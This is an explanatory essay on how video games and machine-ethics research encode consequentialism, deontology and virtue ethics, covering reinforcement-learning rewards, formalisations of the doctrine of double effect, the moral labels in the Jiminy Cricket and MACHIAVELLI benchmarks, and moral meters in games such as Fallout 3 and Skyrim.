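# How games and simulated agents represent ethical theories

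## The three theories and what a program needs in order to represent them

Many video games and computer simulations represent right and wrong in some way. A role-playing game may lower a player's standing for robbing a shopkeeper and raise it for sparing an enemy. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make software choose or assess actions on moral grounds, give simulated agents rewards for cooperating, rules they cannot break, or tendencies meant to resemble character traits. Much of this work borrows from three families of ethical theory, consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Nallur's survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), found no consensus on which theory suits which domain, or on which programming technique suits which theory.

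### What each theory treats as basic

A decision involves the agent who makes it, the choice itself and its alternatives, and the results. *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022) sorts the three theories by which of these matters most. Virtue ethics puts the most weight on the agent, deontology on the choice and its alternatives, and consequentialism on the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism about acts as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, either those of the act itself or those of something related to it, such as a general rule requiring acts of that kind. Jeremy Bentham and the other classic utilitarians held a strict version, in which an act is right if and only if the total good for everyone minus the total bad is greater than for any other act open to the agent. Bentham measured good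 and bad in pleasure and pain, while other consequentialists add knowledge, friendship or fairness. The basic definition doesn't restrict what counts as good, so it would include even a theory on which acts are right if they increase the number of goats in Texas. A programmer who assigns a value to every outcome has therefore written something consequentialist in form, whatever the values are.

A program that represents consequentialism has to preserve the idea that only outcomes matter. If two actions lead to the same results with the same probabilities, they get the same verdict, even if one of them involves breaking a promise. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise can be wrong only because of its effects on people afterwards. Consequentialists who assess rules or institutions rather than acts still look to the consequences of adopting them, according to the International Encyclopedia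 of Ethics' *Consequentialism* (2020).

A programmer has to decide whether actual or expected consequences count. Suppose Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, and the bus crashes and kills the runaway. Alice acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly, if actual consequences determine what is right, but she acted rightly if consequences are weighted by how likely they were. Most consequentialists also separate the standard that makes an act right from the method people should use to choose. The best outcome can determine what is right even when a person does better by following habits or rules of thumb, just as physical laws govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers don't solve equations before they swing.

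According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar forms of deontology hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing one healthy patient and using that patient's organs. A deontologist says the surgeon may not do it, even though more people would live. A program that represents deontology must therefore be able to classify an act as wrong even when it does more good than any alternative.

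On the familiar deontological view, a person may not break a promise even to prevent other people from breaking five. The norm governs each agent's own conduct and does not require anyone to maximise norm-keeping across the world. A consequentialist, by contrast, can count broken promises and violated rights as bad outcomes and try to minimise them. If a programmer stores "promises kept" as a running total and builds an agent to increase it, the program is consequentialist, even though it uses deontological terms. Many deontologists also recognise duties to particular people. Parents owe their own children something they do not owe other children, and a person who makes a promise owes something to its recipient, even if neglecting that recipient would free resources to help more strangers.

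Virtue ethicists begin with character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in certain characteristic ways. Honesty in this sense requires more than making true statements. A trader who never cheats, but only out of fear of getting caught, does not act as an honest person does, because the thought "that would be dishonest" plays no part in the trader's reasons. To represent virtue ethics, a program would have to treat the right act done for the wrong reason as falling short, which is awkward because programs mostly record what someone did. *Virtue Ethics* calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to anyone on the basis of one observed action, or even a series of similar ones, without knowing the reasons behind them.

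A virtuous person also needs practical wisdom, the understanding needed to turn good intentions into good actions. A kind child may hide a painful truth from someone who needs to hear it, not seeing, as a wise adult would, that telling them is kinder. Some philosophers doubt that this understanding could be written down as a set of rules.

The three theories share their main terms. Consequentialists, for example, define virtues as traits that yield good consequences, and deontologists define them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty, while virtue ethicists decline to define virtue by anything more basic. Which theory a programmer has represented therefore depends on what a variable called "honesty" or "duty" responds to and what it can override, not on its name.

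### State, action, policy and reward

Much of the research on simulated agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Four basic terms from reinforcement learning are also useful for describing games. A *state* is the situation as the program represents it, including where the characters stand, what they carry, and who is alive. An *action* is a move available in that state. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its moves. It is usually a set of probabilities, so in a given state the agent might share food nine times in ten and keep it once. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after a move.

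The agent does not simply chase the next reward. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises the expected sum

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the current move, r₁ is the reward for the next, and so on. E is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. It makes later rewards count for less, so whoever sets it decides how far ahead the agent looks. A reward of 3 on every move forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 with γ = 0.9, but only 6 with γ = 0.5.

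The prisoner's dilemma shows the terms at work in about the smallest setting that still contains a moral problem. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
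|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so greed is a reason to defect. If the other player defects, a player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so fear is also a reason to defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. A game like this, in which each player gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it, is called a *social dilemma*.

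Tennant and colleagues had pairs of learning agents play the prisoner's dilemma 10,000 times in a row. In each round an agent could cooperate or defect, and the state was the pair of moves from the round before, which gives four possible states. The reward was either the agent's own payoff from the table, which they call the game reward, or a number computed from some moral standard, such as the sum of both players' payoffs. Most of the moral content of such an experiment is in this second kind of reward, which trains the agent to meet the moral standard in the same game instead of maximizing its own payoff.

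Some of what a program needs to represent an ethical theory is in the state, which is easier to overlook. An agent whose state holds only the last pair of moves cannot treat a partner who betrayed it five rounds ago any differently from one who never did. Changing the reward cannot fix this, because the policy has no information that distinguishes the two partners.

Researchers have since tested language models in the same game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed it in moral settings such as privacy protection and green production, and compared it with a public goods game, where players pay into a common pot. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason is that players can contribute part of a sum to a pot, but in the prisoner's dilemma they must either cooperate fully or not at all.

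### Judging a player and steering an agent

When a human plays a game, the player decides what to do, for reasons the program has no access to. The program can record that the player stole a horse, lower a score, raise the prices in the shops and change the ending. A simulated agent's policy, by contrast, comes from the rewards and rules that the designer supplied, so a moral standard written into them is used both to produce the agent's conduct and to evaluate it.

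Two systems in Nallur's survey show the same contrast outside games. One is a medical program that Anderson and colleagues built to advise on cases such as a patient refusing an antibiotic that could save their life. The program recommended that the nurse try again to change the patient's mind, but the nurse was free to ignore it. The other is the rule-based governor, a module that approves or blocks every plan an autonomous system makes. The same prohibition could be put into either system, but a person could overrule the medical program's advice, while the governor would block any plan that broke the prohibition.

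Mistakes also do more harm when a program uses an ethical theory to steer an agent. A player whose character loses standing for an act of mercy can see that the game is wrong and carry on, but an agent that learns from a faulty reward has no other guide. Nallur describes a robot to which Vanderelst and Winfield gave Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself) as negative values of different sizes, with the largest for harm to humans. Nallur points out that a single typing error in those values could have reversed the robot's priorities without producing an error message.

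The two are harder to tell apart once players know the score exists. A player who gives coins to every beggar in town because each gift adds a point is doing roughly what a reinforcement learner does. A consequentialist would not object to the gifts, since the beggars get the money whatever the player's motive. A virtue ethicist would say that the player, like the trader who deals honestly out of fear, does the right thing without having the virtue.

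### Whose theory is it?

An agent can act in line with an ethical theory without understanding it. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, starts from this point when comparing the three theories in a game based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. He writes that the ethical approach belongs to the designers, not the agents. A designer who favours deontology works out which rules are right and builds an agent that follows them. In Kant's version of deontology, it matters a great deal that agents discover the rules themselves and follow them out of respect for the moral law, but this agent does neither. Bench-Capon concedes that the result may be a "rather thin version" of the theory. We can call any system a *thin implementation* if the designer applies the theory and the program only behaves accordingly.

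The simplest technique Bench-Capon considers shows most clearly how little a program can represent. The designer draws the states as a diagram, with arrows for the actions that lead from one to the next, and deletes the arrows for prohibited actions. The agent then obeys perfectly, but because it has no representation of the prohibited actions, it could never break a rule in the sort of emergency where most people think it should.

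Slavkovik, following the philosopher James Moor, makes a related distinction between *implicit* ethical agents, for which humans have done all the evaluating beforehand, and *explicit* ones, which can work out for themselves that one option is more ethical than another. Even an explicit agent's judgment depends heavily on information that its designers or operators supplied.

Bench-Capon accepts thinness on practical grounds, because society needs machines that behave acceptably now and he thinks machines with moral understanding of their own may be far off. That is reasonable as engineering, but it leaves out more of some theories than of others. Consequentialism loses very little, because whether an act is right doesn't depend on the agent understanding why. Deontology keeps conduct that conforms to duty but loses conduct done from duty. Virtue ethics loses something close to its centre,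 since a virtue is a way of seeing reasons and responding to them, and Bench-Capon's definition of an ethical agent deliberately leaves out motives and mental states. As a behavioural substitute, Ghasemi and Crowley propose treating a virtue as a stable feature of the whole policy, one that persists when the incentives or the partners change. That would expose a trader who is honest only while someone is watching, but a trader who cheats nobody from sheer force of habit would still pass.

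Thinness also makes it hard to infer a theory from behaviour. A designer might delete the arrow for stealing because theft is wrong, or because a calculation showed that stealing leaves everyone worse off. Bench-Capon notes that the two resulting agents could behave identically. The designer's reason determines which theory the agent represents, and the code often doesn't record that reason.

### The healer's choice

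The theories give different results in the following invented case, which is small enough to work through by hand. A healer has five doses of a medicine. Six people will die without it. One of them, Ana, needs all five doses, and the healer has promised to treat her. The other five are strangers who need one dose each. The healer has three options.

| Option | What the healer does | Who survives | Expected survivors |
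|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Gives Ana all five doses | Ana | 1 |
| **B** | Gives each stranger one dose and breaks the promise | The five strangers | 5 |
| **C** | Steals five more doses, to treat everyone | All six with probability 0.8; nobody with probability 0.2, because guards arrest the healer first | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 |

The numbers are based on the assumption that nobody else needs the stolen doses. Ana's chance of living is 1 under A, 0 under B and 0.8 under C. Each stranger's chance is 0 under A, 1 under B and 0.8 under C.

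Without the promise and the theft, this is close to a case made well known by Foot (1967) in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. One patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug, and five others arrive who could each be saved by a fifth of it. Foot thought it plain that the doctor should save the five. She wanted to explain why this does not also justify killing one person to use the body for five others. Her answer was that sharing out the drug involves only conflicting duties to give aid, while killing for spare parts breaches the duty not to injure, which is generally stricter than the duty to give aid. She counts robbing, like killing, among the things people have a duty to refrain from.

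Elizabeth Anscombe was not convinced that the doctor must save the five. In a reply printed directly after the essay in the same journal, she asked whom the doctor would wrong by giving the drug to the one patient who needs all of it. In her view, none of the five can say the doctor owed them the drug. Their number is a good reason to help them, but the doctor does not act badly by failing to act on it.

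The promise changes this exchange, because Ana *can* say that the healer owed it to her. A deontologist therefore has a reason to choose A that is absent from Foot's original case, and will probably rule out C because it involves stealing. The choice between A and B is less certain. Foot allowed that it matters whether a duty to help is strict or a matter of charity, and a promise seems to create a strict duty. But deontologists who let duties vary in weight could decide that saving the five strangers outweighs the promise.

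A consequentialist who counts only the expected number of survivors picks B, which beats C by just 0.2 of a life. If actual results decide and the theft would have succeeded, then C was the right act, because it would have left six people alive, although nobody could have known that beforehand. The promise to Ana matters only through its effects, for example if other patients hear that it was broken and stop trusting healers.

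The virtue ethicist's verdict is harder to match to a single option in the table. A healer who is both loyal and compassionate has reason to treat Ana and reason to treat the strangers, and needs practical wisdom to see which matters more here. A healer who chose B would presumably go to Ana and tell her, and would not find it easy. Bad reasons can also make an otherwise defensible choice wrong. Anscombe saw nothing wrong in saving the one, but added that a rescuer does act badly in choosing rich people over poor ones out of contempt for the poor. Suppose one healer treats Ana because of the promise, and another because Ana is rich and the strangers are beggars. Both chose option A and one person survives in each case, so a program that stores only the option and the outcome will record the same entry for both.

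## Deciding which events count and how to describe them

If a program doesn't record some detail of an event, such as the two healers' different reasons for treating Ana, it can't use that detail in any later judgment, whether it keeps a score, enforces a rule or trains an agent.

### From a change of state to a label

To label an event, a program detects a change of state, classifies it as a type of act, and identifies who did it and whom it affected. It then passes the label to the part of the software that scores players or restrains agents.

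All four steps appear in the code for a window in *The Lurking Horror*, a 1980s text adventure from Infocom. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues added moral labels to this game and 24 others for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which tests how artificial agents behave in them. A player who attacks the window with bare hands only makes noise, and an object that isn't a weapon bounces off. A weapon cracks the glass, and the game sets a marker on the window so that it stays cracked. When the line of code for this change runs, the game prints an identifier, which separate software matches to the entry "negative, others, 2", meaning harm of middling seriousness to someone other than the player. The software then passes on four numbers, (2, 0, 0, 0), for harm to others, harm to the player, good to others and good to the player. A player who eats a cake with "Explode" written on it in icing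 dies and wrecks the room, and gets (2, 3, 0, 0).

The designer brings in moral theory when listing the types of act. MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of labelled text games, has thirteen types of ethical violation, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reprints their definitions. Under these definitions, option C in the healer's choice (steal more doses) counts as "stealing", and option B (treat the five strangers) falls under "promises" because the healer breaks one. Option A (treat Ana) might get no label, although five people die, or an annotator might mark it under "fairness", whose definition covers preferential treatment.

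A classic utilitarian could store only the expected number of survivors, but a deontologist needs these labels. For Kant's ethics, the entry would also have to include the maxim, the principle on which the healer acts.

### What a simple flag leaves out

Suppose a program records a theft whenever another character's property enters the healer's bag. It does so even if the healer picked up the wrong box or believed that the doses belonged to the clinic. A program cannot detect a player's beliefs, but its designer can control what the player sees. In the fantasy role-playing game *Oblivion*, a red hand appears over any item that belongs to someone, according to UESP, a fan-run encyclopedia of the series. A player who takes the item anyway can hardly claim not to have known. Accidental actions are harder to handle. In *Crimson Desert*, a player can commit an assault by swinging a sword at the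 wrong moment, and Gamer Guides acknowledges that player error is hard to account for.

In an attempt, unlike in an accident, the agent intends a result that does not occur. In *Ballyhoo*, another Infocom game, an agent tries to take a blind guard's glasses, but the game does not allow it. Hendrycks and colleagues label this as attempted theft, one degree lower than theft. In MACHIAVELLI, annotators may use the label "intending harm" only if the harm has not occurred. If it has, they mark physical or non-physical harm instead, so a planned injury and an accidental one can get the same label.

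Omissions are hard to catch in the detection step because they often produce no change that the code could trace to the player. The healer who chooses A, for example, does nothing to the five strangers. To attribute their deaths to the healer, a designer would have to specify which deaths a player could have prevented and when the chance to prevent them ended.

Consent matters even though it may not show in the physical event. For example, a surgeon and an attacker both cut someone with a blade. *Skyrim*, the sequel to *Oblivion*, represents permission as facts that the program can check. According to CreationKit Wiki's *Crime*, the player trespasses by entering an area marked "Off Limits" or by failing to leave when the owner says so. *Oblivion* treats self-defence similarly. UESP's *Crime Overview* lists attacking or killing a friendly character as a crime but excludes players who are defending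 themselves. Each such exception works only in the circumstances that the designer foresaw.

### Crimes that count only if somebody sees them

In *Skyrim*, a crime leads to a bounty only if a character who reports crimes witnesses it. If the player kills the last witness before the guards arrive, the game removes the bounty. A thief who murders the only onlooker can therefore end up with a smaller bounty than one who steals and runs. The game also keeps a separate bounty for each of its nine regions, as UESPWiki's *Skyrim:Crime* notes, so a murderer wanted in one region can have no bounty in the next.

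This is a reasonable model of what people in each region know, though it would be absurd as a measure of wrongdoing. *Moral calculus in videogames*, an essay on how games keep moral scores, distinguishes judgments built into the game world from judgments built into its characters. "Killing innocent people is evil" is a rule built into the world. Built into the characters, it becomes something like "decent people who know that you kill innocent people will think badly of you". A player can avoid the characters' judgment by staying hidden, it may come late, and characters may disagree about it, but none of this affects whether the killing was wrong.

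A consequentialist has some reason to care about witnesses, since the healer's broken promise damages trust only if someone learns of it. But Ana is dead either way, and when nobody sees the act, a witness system leaves her death out of the record too. It also gives players the same motive as the trader who deals honestly for fear of getting caught.

Some games record both what the player did and what other characters saw. In *Oblivion*, witnesses to a crime like the player less, and a victim who witnesses it reacts more strongly, but the player's journal lists every crime, seen or unseen. In *Crimson Desert*, any crime reduces the player's Contribution, one of the game's running totals, but the game places a bounty on the player only if a character sees the crime.

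### The doctrine of double effect

Whether a harm was a means or a side effect is harder to record than whether anyone saw it, because it is a relation between two events. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for two people. Someone could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one person, or could stop it by pushing one person in front of it. The numbers are the same, but many people accept the switch and reject the push. The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, explains the difference by saying that the push uses a person's death to save the others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give these conditions for a permissible action:

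1. No rule forbids the action in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

They formalised the first four in a logic that has operators for belief, intention and obligation. They left the fifth for later work because it involves reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute. For the second condition, they give each fact f a value μ(f, y) at each time y, and require that

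Σ [ total μ(f, y) of the facts the action brings about − total μ(f, y) of the facts it ends ] > γ

where Σ adds up the moments from just after the action to a chosen horizon H. In their trolley simulation a death is worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.5. Counting each death once, both switching and pushing prevent two deaths and cause one, for a net benefit of 1. Both actions also meet the first and third conditions. Only the fourth separates them, and pushing fails it.

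To test the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, and checks whether the good effect still follows. If the person on the side track did not exist, switching the trolley would still save the two, so that person's death is a side effect. If the person next to the main track did not exist, there would be nobody to push and the two would die, so that person's death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the definition is "far from perfect". One difficulty is that deleting a person also removes everything else that person did. If the person on the side track had earlier unlocked the shed that contains the switch, deleting that person would leave the shed locked and the two would die. The program would then classify the death as a means, although the rescue didn't depend on it.

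The third condition requires information about intentions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a program cannot always infer these from what an agent values. Most people would value a million-dollar win very highly without intending to win, because they don't expect to succeed. They also imagine two self-driving cars with the same options and the same utilities, each of which hits a dog to avoid hitting a person. If one car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, only that car's action violates the doctrine. In the trolley simulation, the agent's intention to save the two people follows from an obligation that the researchers wrote into the program. When a system exposes only its inputs and actions, nobody can check whether it complies. A game likewise has access only to what a human player is shown and does, so the formalism would not help it tell the two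 healers apart.

### Means and side effects in a causal model

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent) is a software library that traces causes, instead of deleting people from the scenario, to test whether something is used as a means. Its core is a model checker, a program that tests whether a logical formula is true in a model of a situation (*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, 2018). The ethical principles are written as formulas. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how double effect works in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA.

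A Juno model lists the possible actions, the background facts, the possible consequences, the value of each, and the consequences that each action aims at. Every consequence also has a *mechanism*, a formula for the conditions under which it occurs. Suppose a trolley is heading for five people and a lever would divert it towards one. A simple model has three mechanisms:

- diverted := pull_lever
- one_dies := diverted
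- five_live := diverted

Let the death be worth −1, the survival of the five +5, and everything else 0. The agent who pulls the lever intends five_live.

In this system, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To check whether the death causes the rescue, Juno sets one_dies to false, removes its mechanism so that nothing makes it true again, and recalculates everything else. The trolley still goes down the side track and the five still live, so the death is a side effect.

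If the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it, the model might be:

- one_dies := push
- five_live := one_dies

With one_dies set to false, five_live becomes false as well. The death is now a means, and pushing fails one of the five conditions that Dennis and Fisher list:

| Condition | Pulling the lever | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself has no negative value | 0: passes | 0: passes |
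| No intended consequence has a negative value | Passes | Passes |
| At least one intended consequence has a positive value | +5: passes | +5: passes |
| No negative consequence causes a positive one | Passes | **Fails** |
| The values of all consequences add up to more than 0 | 5 − 1 = 4: passes | 5 − 1 = 4: passes |

This result depends on how the modeller describes the push. Someone could object that what stops the trolley is a body on the track, and that the death adds nothing:

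- body_on_track := push
- one_dies := body_on_track
- five_live := body_on_track

Setting one_dies to false now leaves the five alive, so pushing passes every condition. Apart from the names, this model is the same as the lever model. The modeller could restore the prohibition by giving body_on_track its own negative value, but would have to decide that it should have one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's cruder test gives the expected answer here, because deleting the person removes both the body and the death.

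Dennis and Fisher ran into a similar problem by accident. They modelled a smart home that could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. There was a fire at night, and people needed light to leave. People's safety was worth 10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. The total was positive, at 9, but the system would not start the evacuation. The lights were a negative consequence that helped cause everyone's escape, so the system treated them as a forbidden means. The researchers could not at first agree on a solution. They now lean towards modelling the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights, which would remove the negative value from the chain that leads to safety. They conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a model, since many of them would have missed this problem too. An agent that uses HERA cannot correct such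 a mistake either. Nallur points out that a human has to build the causal model in advance and the agent cannot modify it.

The healer who chooses B passes the test for means because the five strangers would still live if Ana survived without the medicine, which makes her death a side effect. The modeler has to add the promise separately, as a rule against the action or as a negative value on it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version cannot evaluate option C because it has no way to represent the 20% chance of arrest.

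### Labelling whole games

Trolley models contain a handful of variables, while the 25 games in Hendrycks and colleagues' Jiminy Cricket collection have more than 400,000 lines of source code. Over six months, graduate and undergraduate students who also co-wrote the paper learned Infocom's programming language, read through the code and wrote 3,712 annotations. They marked an event if it was morally relevant under at least one of five traditions: jurisprudence, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism or ordinary morality. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, but not which tradition made it relevant. An agent that minimises the total score for bad events is therefore not following any single theory.

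The labels are also *pro tanto*, so an act counts as bad if it is bad in some respect, even if something else outweighs it. Smashing a window to escape a disaster still counts as property damage. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the annotations with automated tools and by playing the games.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, then tested whether people who saw the situations in context would give them the same labels. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 210 situations in the same format after seeing the 15 preceding turns. The workers considered 81% of the situations morally relevant. They agreed with the original label on good or bad 67% of the time, on that and who was affected 50% of the time, and on the complete label, including seriousness, 24% of the time. They didn't agree closely with each other either. Krippendorff's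 alpha for good or bad was 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Ammanabrolu and colleagues kept only the good-or-bad part of the labels for their main experiments, which seems right given these figures.

MACHIAVELLI, which researchers at Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon released in 2023, was too large for this kind of hand labelling. It has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with 572,322 scenes and 2,861,610 annotations, five per scene. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 324*, reports that the language model GPT-4 sped up the labelling. The researchers checked its labels against "gold" labels, which combined the judgments of several experts, and found that GPT-4's labels matched these better than the average crowdworker's did. This supports using the model in place of a single crowdworker, but the average crowdworker is an easy standard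 to beat if crowdworkers disagree as much as they did over Jiminy Cricket.

Software that learns from these labels has particular trouble with rare acts. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each type of act. The stealing classifier found 97.6% of the thefts, but its overall scores imply that only about 6% of the scenes it flagged contained a theft. The fairness classifier was the least accurate, at 67%. It had few examples of unfairness to learn from, and a scene may not show how the player treated anyone else.

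Researchers still use MACHIAVELLI. *porting machiavelli to inspect* describes a recent rebuild for Inspect, a widely used framework for testing AI models, and reports that the Claude models then available often did no better than random choice. Each model played each game only once, so the scores are rough. It also notes that the models see only the current scene and none of the history. A model can therefore break a promise it has no record of making and get the same label as a deliberate promise-breaker.

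Newer environments attach labels in other ways. In *Survival Games* (2025), language-model agents live in an isolated town with little food, and the evaluation marks each type of wrongdoing as present or absent based on the situation, rather than using labels fixed in advance for each scene. MoralityGym (2026) ties its labels to norms. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a recorded version of six chapters of *Detroit: Become Human*, a game in which players control androids, covering 680 branching paths. Three of its authors rated the 63 options in 30 dilemmas as +1, 0 or −1 for preventing harm to humans, obeying humans and self-preservation. Their independent ratings agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement), although people who share a rubric they designed should agree more than crowdworkers do. The raters treated one character, a girl called Alice,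 as human in the earlier chapters because the player does not learn until late in the story that she is an android.

In one of these dilemmas, an android can shoot another android in exchange for information that would help to protect humans. For preventing harm, the raters gave shooting +1 and refusing −1. Li and colleagues also gave twelve models from 2024 and 2025 a similar choice in a separate text prompt, and seven of them refused more often than not. In a trolley case, all twelve were nearly always willing to sacrifice an android to save a human. Li and colleagues call this inconsistent, but the doctrine of double effect may distinguish the two cases in the same way, since the shooting is a means of getting the information. The ratings don't record that distinction, so an agent that refuses to kill as a means scores lower for preventing harm than one that shoots.

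## Moral meters, and games that do without them

Once a game has labelled an act as a theft or a rescue, a programmer can attach a number to the label and have the game add it to a running total. That total is a moral meter, even if the player can't see it. *Ultima IV* kept hidden scores for eight virtues in 1985, but visible meters became popular only after *Star Wars: Knights of the Old Republic* in 2003, according to *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021).

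### The meter as an algorithm

Let s be the player's score, w(e) the weight that the designer has given to event e, and L the largest score the meter allows. Each time a labelled event occurs, the program computes

s ← max(−L, min(L, s + w(e)))

In words, it adds the weight and cuts off anything past the limit at either end. *The Great Fire*, a game that researchers at Macquarie University built for their experiments, works this way. The score starts at 0 and L is 100. A practice choice at the start adds nothing, and then seven choices each move the score 15 points towards Good or Evil. Seven good choices would add up to 105, so the player ends on 100.

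In longer games, the limit can make the final score depend on the order of a player's deeds. Suppose a player does seven good deeds and then one evil one, at 15 points each. The score climbs to 100, stops there, and then drops to 85. If the evil deed comes first, the score falls to −15 and then climbs by 105 to 90. The five-point difference comes only from where the designer put the limit, although someone might argue that a person who has reformed deserves more credit than one who has lapsed.

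A moral score affects the game when it crosses a threshold. *Fallout 3* keeps a running total called karma and converts it into categories such as Good, Neutral or Evil, which affect the scripted story. In *Knights of the Old Republic*, the player's position between the light and dark sides of the Force changes the character's appearance and determines which abilities are available. *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?* (Heron and Belford, 2014) points out that games often reserve late powers, equipment and lines of dialogue for players whose score is far enough in one direction. If the best good power requires a score of 80 and the best evil power requires −80, a player who decides each case on its merits may get neither. This rewards players for picking a side early and staying on it, even when the designer's labelling of a choice as good or evil seems wrong.

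### One scale, two tallies or several reputations

The tabletop game *Dungeons & Dragons* has long sorted characters by alignment, on a grid with good, neutral and evil along one side and lawful, neutral and chaotic along the other. *Moral calculus in videogames* compares the usual video game meter to an alignment that changes as the player acts. Most games with such a meter kept only the good–evil axis.

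*Knights of the Old Republic*, *Fable* and *Fallout 3* all use a single moral scale. In *Fable*, every character immediately knows the player's standing, which is hard to explain by gossip alone. *Moral calculus in videogames* suggests treating this as a thought experiment about a world in which good and evil are absolute and everyone learns at once how a person has been judged. The score is easier to justify in *Knights of the Old Republic*, because in the *Star Wars* stories a person's moral character affects what they can do with the Force.

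Other games keep good and bad deeds in separate tallies. Heron and Belford give the example of *Mass Effect 3*, which awards points for Paragon (roughly, compassionate and heroic) and Renegade (ruthless and selfish) conduct, although they class the first two *Mass Effect* games as single scales. *Fallout: New Vegas* keeps the karma score but makes it much less important than a set of reputations, which measure how each faction regards the player. Formosa, Ryan and Staines (2016), in *Papers, Please and the Systemic Approach to Engaging Ethical Expertise in Videogames*, think this encourages players to see themselves through other people's eyes.

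These designs preserve different amounts of what happened. Suppose a player commits a theft worth minus 5 and then gives five gifts worth plus 1 each. With these invented weights, the records would look like this:

| Design | After doing nothing | After one theft and five gifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Single scale** | 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| **Two tallies** | Good 0, bad 0 | Good 5, bad 5 |
| **Reputation by faction** | 0 with everyone | −5 with the victim's faction, +5 with the beggars' faction |

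A single scale gives the same score to a thief whose good deeds offset his thefts and a bystander who does nothing. Separate tallies of good and bad deeds distinguish them, and faction reputations also keep some record of whom the player harmed and helped. But a reputation measures esteem, so it has the same weakness as the witness systems in *Skyrim*. A faction can be wrong about the player or approve of something terrible.

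Some games keep a separate approval score for each companion. *It's a terrible choice to make but also a necessary one* (Wright and Denisova, 2024) describes a menu in *Dragon Age: Origins* that shows how many approval points the player has with each companion. Moral decisions and gifts both change the number, so a player who offends a companion's principles can make up for it with gifts. The later *Dragon Age: Inquisition* hides the numbers and displays messages such as "Solas greatly disapproves".

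### Which theory does a meter encode?

Heron and Belford call these systems utilitarian. They argue that designers rely on outcomes instead of intentions because a program can't detect intentions. Their example is *Fallout: New Vegas*, where killing the raiders known as Fiends moves the player's karma towards good, even if the player kills them for fun.

This is right about motives, but it doesn't show that the meter measures outcomes. Ryan, Staines and Formosa (2016), in *Four Lenses for Designing Morally Engaging Games*, note that *Fallout 3* rewards killing violent raiders, even if they are asleep and unarmed, and deducts karma for stealing medical supplies, even if the player needs them to treat a life-threatening injury. A utilitarian would want to know how a raider's death affected everyone, but the game checks only that the victim belonged to a category its designers had marked as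 evil. A list of act types with fixed marks looks more like a deontologist's list of duties. Adding up the marks is consequentialist in form, and the result, "Good" or "Evil", describes the player's character. A typical meter therefore combines parts of each theory.

The theft and the five gifts show what each theory loses in the process. A consequentialist doesn't object to adding good and bad together, but the numbers have to track real effects. The fifth gift to the same beggar probably does less good than the first, and the stolen purse may have held a month's rent. *Fallout 3* gives the same karma for each bottle of water, so, as Formosa, Ryan and Staines note, a player can make up for mass murder by giving beggars enough bottles. A consequentialist would also compare the theft with what else the player could have done. Giving the five gifts without stealing anything would have been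 better, and the later gifts don't change that.

A deontologist would ask whom the player wronged. The victim of the theft has a claim to get the money back, and gifts to five other people don't change that. A player can also give the five gifts first and then steal and still have a clear score, as if the gifts permitted the theft.

For a virtue ethicist, the reason for the gifts matters most. Giving them out of remorse reflects well on the player, but giving them to get the score back to zero is closer to paying a fine.

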